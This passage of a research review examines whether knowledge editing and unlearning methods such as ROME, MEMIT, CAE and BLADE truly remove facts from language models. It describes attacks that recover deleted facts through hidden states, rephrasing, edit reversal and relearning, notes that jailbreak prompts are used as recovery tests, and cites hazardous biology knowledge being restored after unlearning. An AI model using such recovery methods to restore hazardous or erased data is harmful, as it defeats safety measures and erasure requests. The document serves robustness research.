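| Editor and objective | CounterFact, hidden states ↓ | CounterFact, rephrasing ↓ | zsRE, hidden states ↓ | zsRE, rephrasing ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, answer "dummy" | 37.7 | 29.0 | 59.1 | 13.0 |
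| ROME, false answer | 99.8 | 20.1 | 45.1 | 10.4 |
| ROME, true answer less probable | 25.4 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| ROME, uncertain at every chosen layer | 2.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| MEMIT, answer "dummy" | 72.6 | 49.3 | 88.6 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT, false answer | 98.8 | 36.4 | 89.7 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT, true answer less probable | 46.2 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 22.2 |
| MEMIT, uncertain at every chosen layer | 39.0 | 50.8 | 39.9 | 29.7 |

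The 89 per cent figure that Patil and colleagues highlight is for MEMIT on zsRE, with "dummy" as the new answer. Their highest rates, close to 100 per cent, come from edits that insert a false answer. They include these edits only for comparison, since nobody would want a model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions. "Dummy" worked better than "I don't know", so the table may overstate how well real refusals work.

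Part of the success could be luck, because 20 plausible guesses at a country or language may include the right one even if the model never learned the fact. But luck is a weaker explanation for why a single guess still recovered 18 per cent of the CounterFact answers that ROME had deleted.

In most cases, MEMIT left more facts recoverable than ROME did. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable, but they also note that MEMIT's edits were weaker and did less damage to other facts. CAE also spreads its change over several layers, so it may be vulnerable in the same way. However, it edits from dozens of prompts instead of one, so its recovery rates could be quite different.

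The best defence also deleted the fact from intermediate layers, by making the predictions read from them as uncertain as possible. With ROME, it cut the success rate of attacks on hidden states to below 3 per cent. Rephrased questions still recovered 28 per cent of the CounterFact answers, about as many as without the defence. With MEMIT, attacks on hidden states still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

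No defence worked against every attack. Adding paraphrases to the edit helped against rephrased questions only when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases. Stronger edits reduced the leaks but changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

These results are from 2023, on an old model, and each edit deleted a single fact. Training methods have the same problem, though. Shankar and colleagues cite later tests on hazardous biology knowledge in which an attacker with access to the model's internals, without modifying any weights, restored accuracy to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

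### Does it matter which weights change?

A fact might survive because the editor changed the wrong weights. Locate-then-edit methods use causal tracing to find the right ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing does this by comparing, for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success when it edited that layer.

The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. However, ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain.

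The study also tried erasing facts by making the true answer less probable instead of inserting a new one. Knowing where a fact is stored hardly helped, even though it should help most with erasure. Across all the editors and versions of the task, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation.

The proposed explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so the model may still contain the original fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares successful and failed edits after they are made. It finds that attention in the middle and late layers mainly promotes the new answer in successful edits, which fits this explanation.

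Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, are more optimistic about localisation. Many methods choose components by how much they affect the output. Guo and colleagues instead look for the components that retrieve facts by connecting a subject's name to a representation of its attributes, and train only those. By this distinction, causal tracing is output-based, since it measures how far a hidden state restores the right answer.

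One of their tests makes a model forget which sport basketball players play. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. The second trains the model on the remaining facts, and the third on general text. The table compares accuracies for the fact-lookup components with those for components chosen by *attribution patching*, an output-based method.

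| Components trained | Basketball players ↓ | Other facts ↑ | Basketball players, multiple choice ↓ | General knowledge (MMLU) ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |

The two models perform almost identically on direct questions. Only the multiple-choice questions show that one of them can still identify the right sport most of the time.

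The low score of 0.110 may also overstate how much the model forgot, because every forgotten athlete plays basketball and a model could score low by never choosing basketball for anyone. If each question has four options, a model that had simply lost the facts would score about 0.25 by guessing, so a score well below that suggests that the model avoids the right answer.

According to *Mechanistic Unlearning*, training the lookup components also made both the athlete facts and the CounterFact facts harder to relearn, and disrupted the model's latent knowledge more than the alternatives did. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), reports that unlearning with components chosen by automated methods needed smaller weight changes but was much less robust. Small weight changes are usually considered good in editing, but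 they may be a drawback if the aim is to remove knowledge.

The two studies of localisation are compatible because they measure different things. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* measures whether an edit changes the model's output, and editing almost any layer seems to do that. Guo and colleagues examine what knowledge remains after the output has changed, which clearly depended on the choice of weights. However, their results don't support using causal tracing to choose the layer, and they come from training selected components rather than computing an edit with a formula.

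### Undoing a low-rank change

ROME and MEMIT add a matrix to the original weights, so anyone who knows this matrix can subtract it. If the developer also released the unedited model, people can use that instead. Undoing an edit with only the edited model is harder, but a low-rank change can leave a recognisable trace.

The singular value decomposition shows why. It splits a matrix into rank-one components, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Suppose the original matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(1, 1, 1)$ and a rank-one edit adds 9 to the first entry. The edited matrix $\operatorname{diag}(10, 1, 1)$ has one component far stronger than the others. Reducing its singular value from 10 to 1 restores the original matrix exactly. Deleting the component gives $\operatorname{diag}(0, 1, 1)$, which removes both the edit and part of the original. An edit that added only 0.1 would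 be much harder to notice in a real matrix, whose singular values vary.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to undo chosen edits and keep the rest. The method is meant as a defense in case someone has inserted harmful edits into a model that also contains useful ones. It builds on work by Youssef and colleagues, who reversed all the edits at once by deleting the strongest components.

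Jiang and colleagues split the edited matrix into its $r$ strongest components and a remainder $W_{\text{res}}$, which they leave alone. They then shrink individual entries of the singular vectors in the strong part:

$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + \tilde U_r \Sigma_r \tilde V_r^\top.$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ holds the original singular values, and $\tilde U_r$ and $\tilde V_r$ are the singular vectors after shrinking and rescaling to their original lengths. The method learns how much to shrink each entry. For the selected facts, its target is the predictions of a model with all the strong components removed, which is a rough substitute for the lost original. It also penalises changes at tokens other than the last subject token.

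Jiang and colleagues tested reversal on edits made with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SimIE in five models. After reversal, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME still agreed with its edited version on 74 per cent of the facts whose edits were meant to stay, compared with 21 per cent when the strong components were deleted altogether. They conclude that different edits can be separated if there aren't too many of them.

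Their tests used ordinary factual edits from CounterFact and zsRE, where a new answer had replaced the old one. MEMIT's formula suggests that edits for forgetting an entity could be at least as exposed. If every prompt gets the same residual $r$, then $R = r\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and the update becomes

$$\Delta = r\left(\mathbf{1}^\top K^\top (K_rK_r^\top + KK^\top)^{-1}\right).$$

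The update is one column times one row, so it has rank one even if it comes from 70 prompts. The agreement that helps an edit work across many questions would also concentrate the edit in a single component. CAE only approximates this case, because it aligns edited states and spreads the change over several layers. The component would also still have to be strong enough to stand out.

ZeroUnlearn, by contrast, multiplies a matrix by a projection. This discards part of the matrix, and nobody can reconstruct that part from the edited matrix alone.

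### Facts that return after other deletions

A deleted fact can also become more probable again without anyone trying to restore it. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, deleted several concepts from the same model one after another and measured how the later deletions affected the earlier ones.

The study uses a method called AI Engram, which computes the part of a weight matrix associated with a concept:

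$$W^+ = W\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^\dagger.$$

The matrices $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ summarise a layer's inputs on sentences about the concept and on other sentences, and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Each "cut" weakens this part of the weights in every layer, whereas ROME adds a rank-one matrix to one layer to produce a new answer. A cut doesn't specify a new answer, and its rank can be much higher.

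Schessl used three small models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters and six concepts, and computed the cut for each concept from four sentences about it. In the main sequence, Schessl deleted the Eiffel Tower's location, then the Colosseum's, then the link between insulin and the pancreas. The table shows the loss, in nats, on a separate question about the Eiffel Tower. A higher loss means the right answer is less probable.

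| Model | Before any cut | After deletion | After later cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | 13.20 | 9.88 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.05 | 8.91 | 4.85 |

In the third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the loss changed by only about 0.3. It was already 6.03 before any cut, so this model had hardly learned the fact.

The loss falls substantially, but not enough to bring the answer back. A loss of 13.20 corresponds to an average probability per token of about 0.0002 per cent, and a loss of 9.88 to about 0.005 per cent. In Qwen2-0.5B, the probability rose from about 0.01 to 0.8 per cent, compared with 95 per cent before the first cut. Schessl also mentions that the loss in Qwen3-0.6B rose at one point during the sequence, but doesn't make clear whether 13.20 was measured before or after that rise. If it was measured after, the final loss may be closer to the loss immediately after deletion.

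The order of the deletions also mattered. In Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in one order left the loss for the Colosseum at 0.85, while the opposite order raised it to 6.50. Each result comes from a single deterministic run, so the study can't show how common such effects are.

CAE's sequential test looks more reassuring, since Stephen King's forget score stayed low as CAE removed four more people. But that score depends on the text of the replies, so it would probably not reflect a rise in probability from 0.0002 to 0.005 per cent, because the model would still give another answer. Schessl recommends repeating the check for forgotten facts after every later edit, which seems sensible for any of these methods.

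### Relearning

Relearning tests deliberately train the model again. BLADE, a method by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, shows how much this can change the result. It trains LoRA matrices until the model's predictions about the forgotten authors are highly uncertain. On Llama-3.2-1B, two kinds of jailbreak prompt then recovered the answer in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then trained the unlearned models for one pass over TOFU's forgotten questions and answers. BLADE's combined score for forgetting and utility fell by an average of 69 per cent across two model sizes and three forget sets, from about 0.82 to roughly 0.25. The score of PDU, the strongest rival on TOFU, fell by 61 per cent. SimNPO, another method, scored about 0.25 on the smaller model without any relearning, and that model still gave the true answers a probability of around 0.85.

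The test used only one random seed, and it trained the model on the answers it was supposed to have forgotten. A model that had never seen the authors would also learn from this training, so without the same test on the retrained model, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from knowledge that survived in the weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues themselves suspect that BLADE changes the model just enough to remove the traces of the forgotten data from its output.

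BLADE also leaves the knowledge in place more literally, because the original weights stay frozen and switching off the LoRA matrices restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to undo. But a provider that receives an erasure request still has the data in usable form unless it merges the matrices into the weights and destroys the original copy.

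BLADE and the method of Guo and colleagues both train the model, so their results don't show how well an edit made with MEMIT or CAE would resist relearning. A more informative test for entity-level unlearning would be to train the model on some facts about the entity and test it on others. For example, after using CAE to remove one of TOFU's fictional authors, one could train both the edited model and the retain model on ten of the questions about that author, then test them on the other ten. If the edited model answered more of those correctly than the retain model, the knowledge must have survived the edit.
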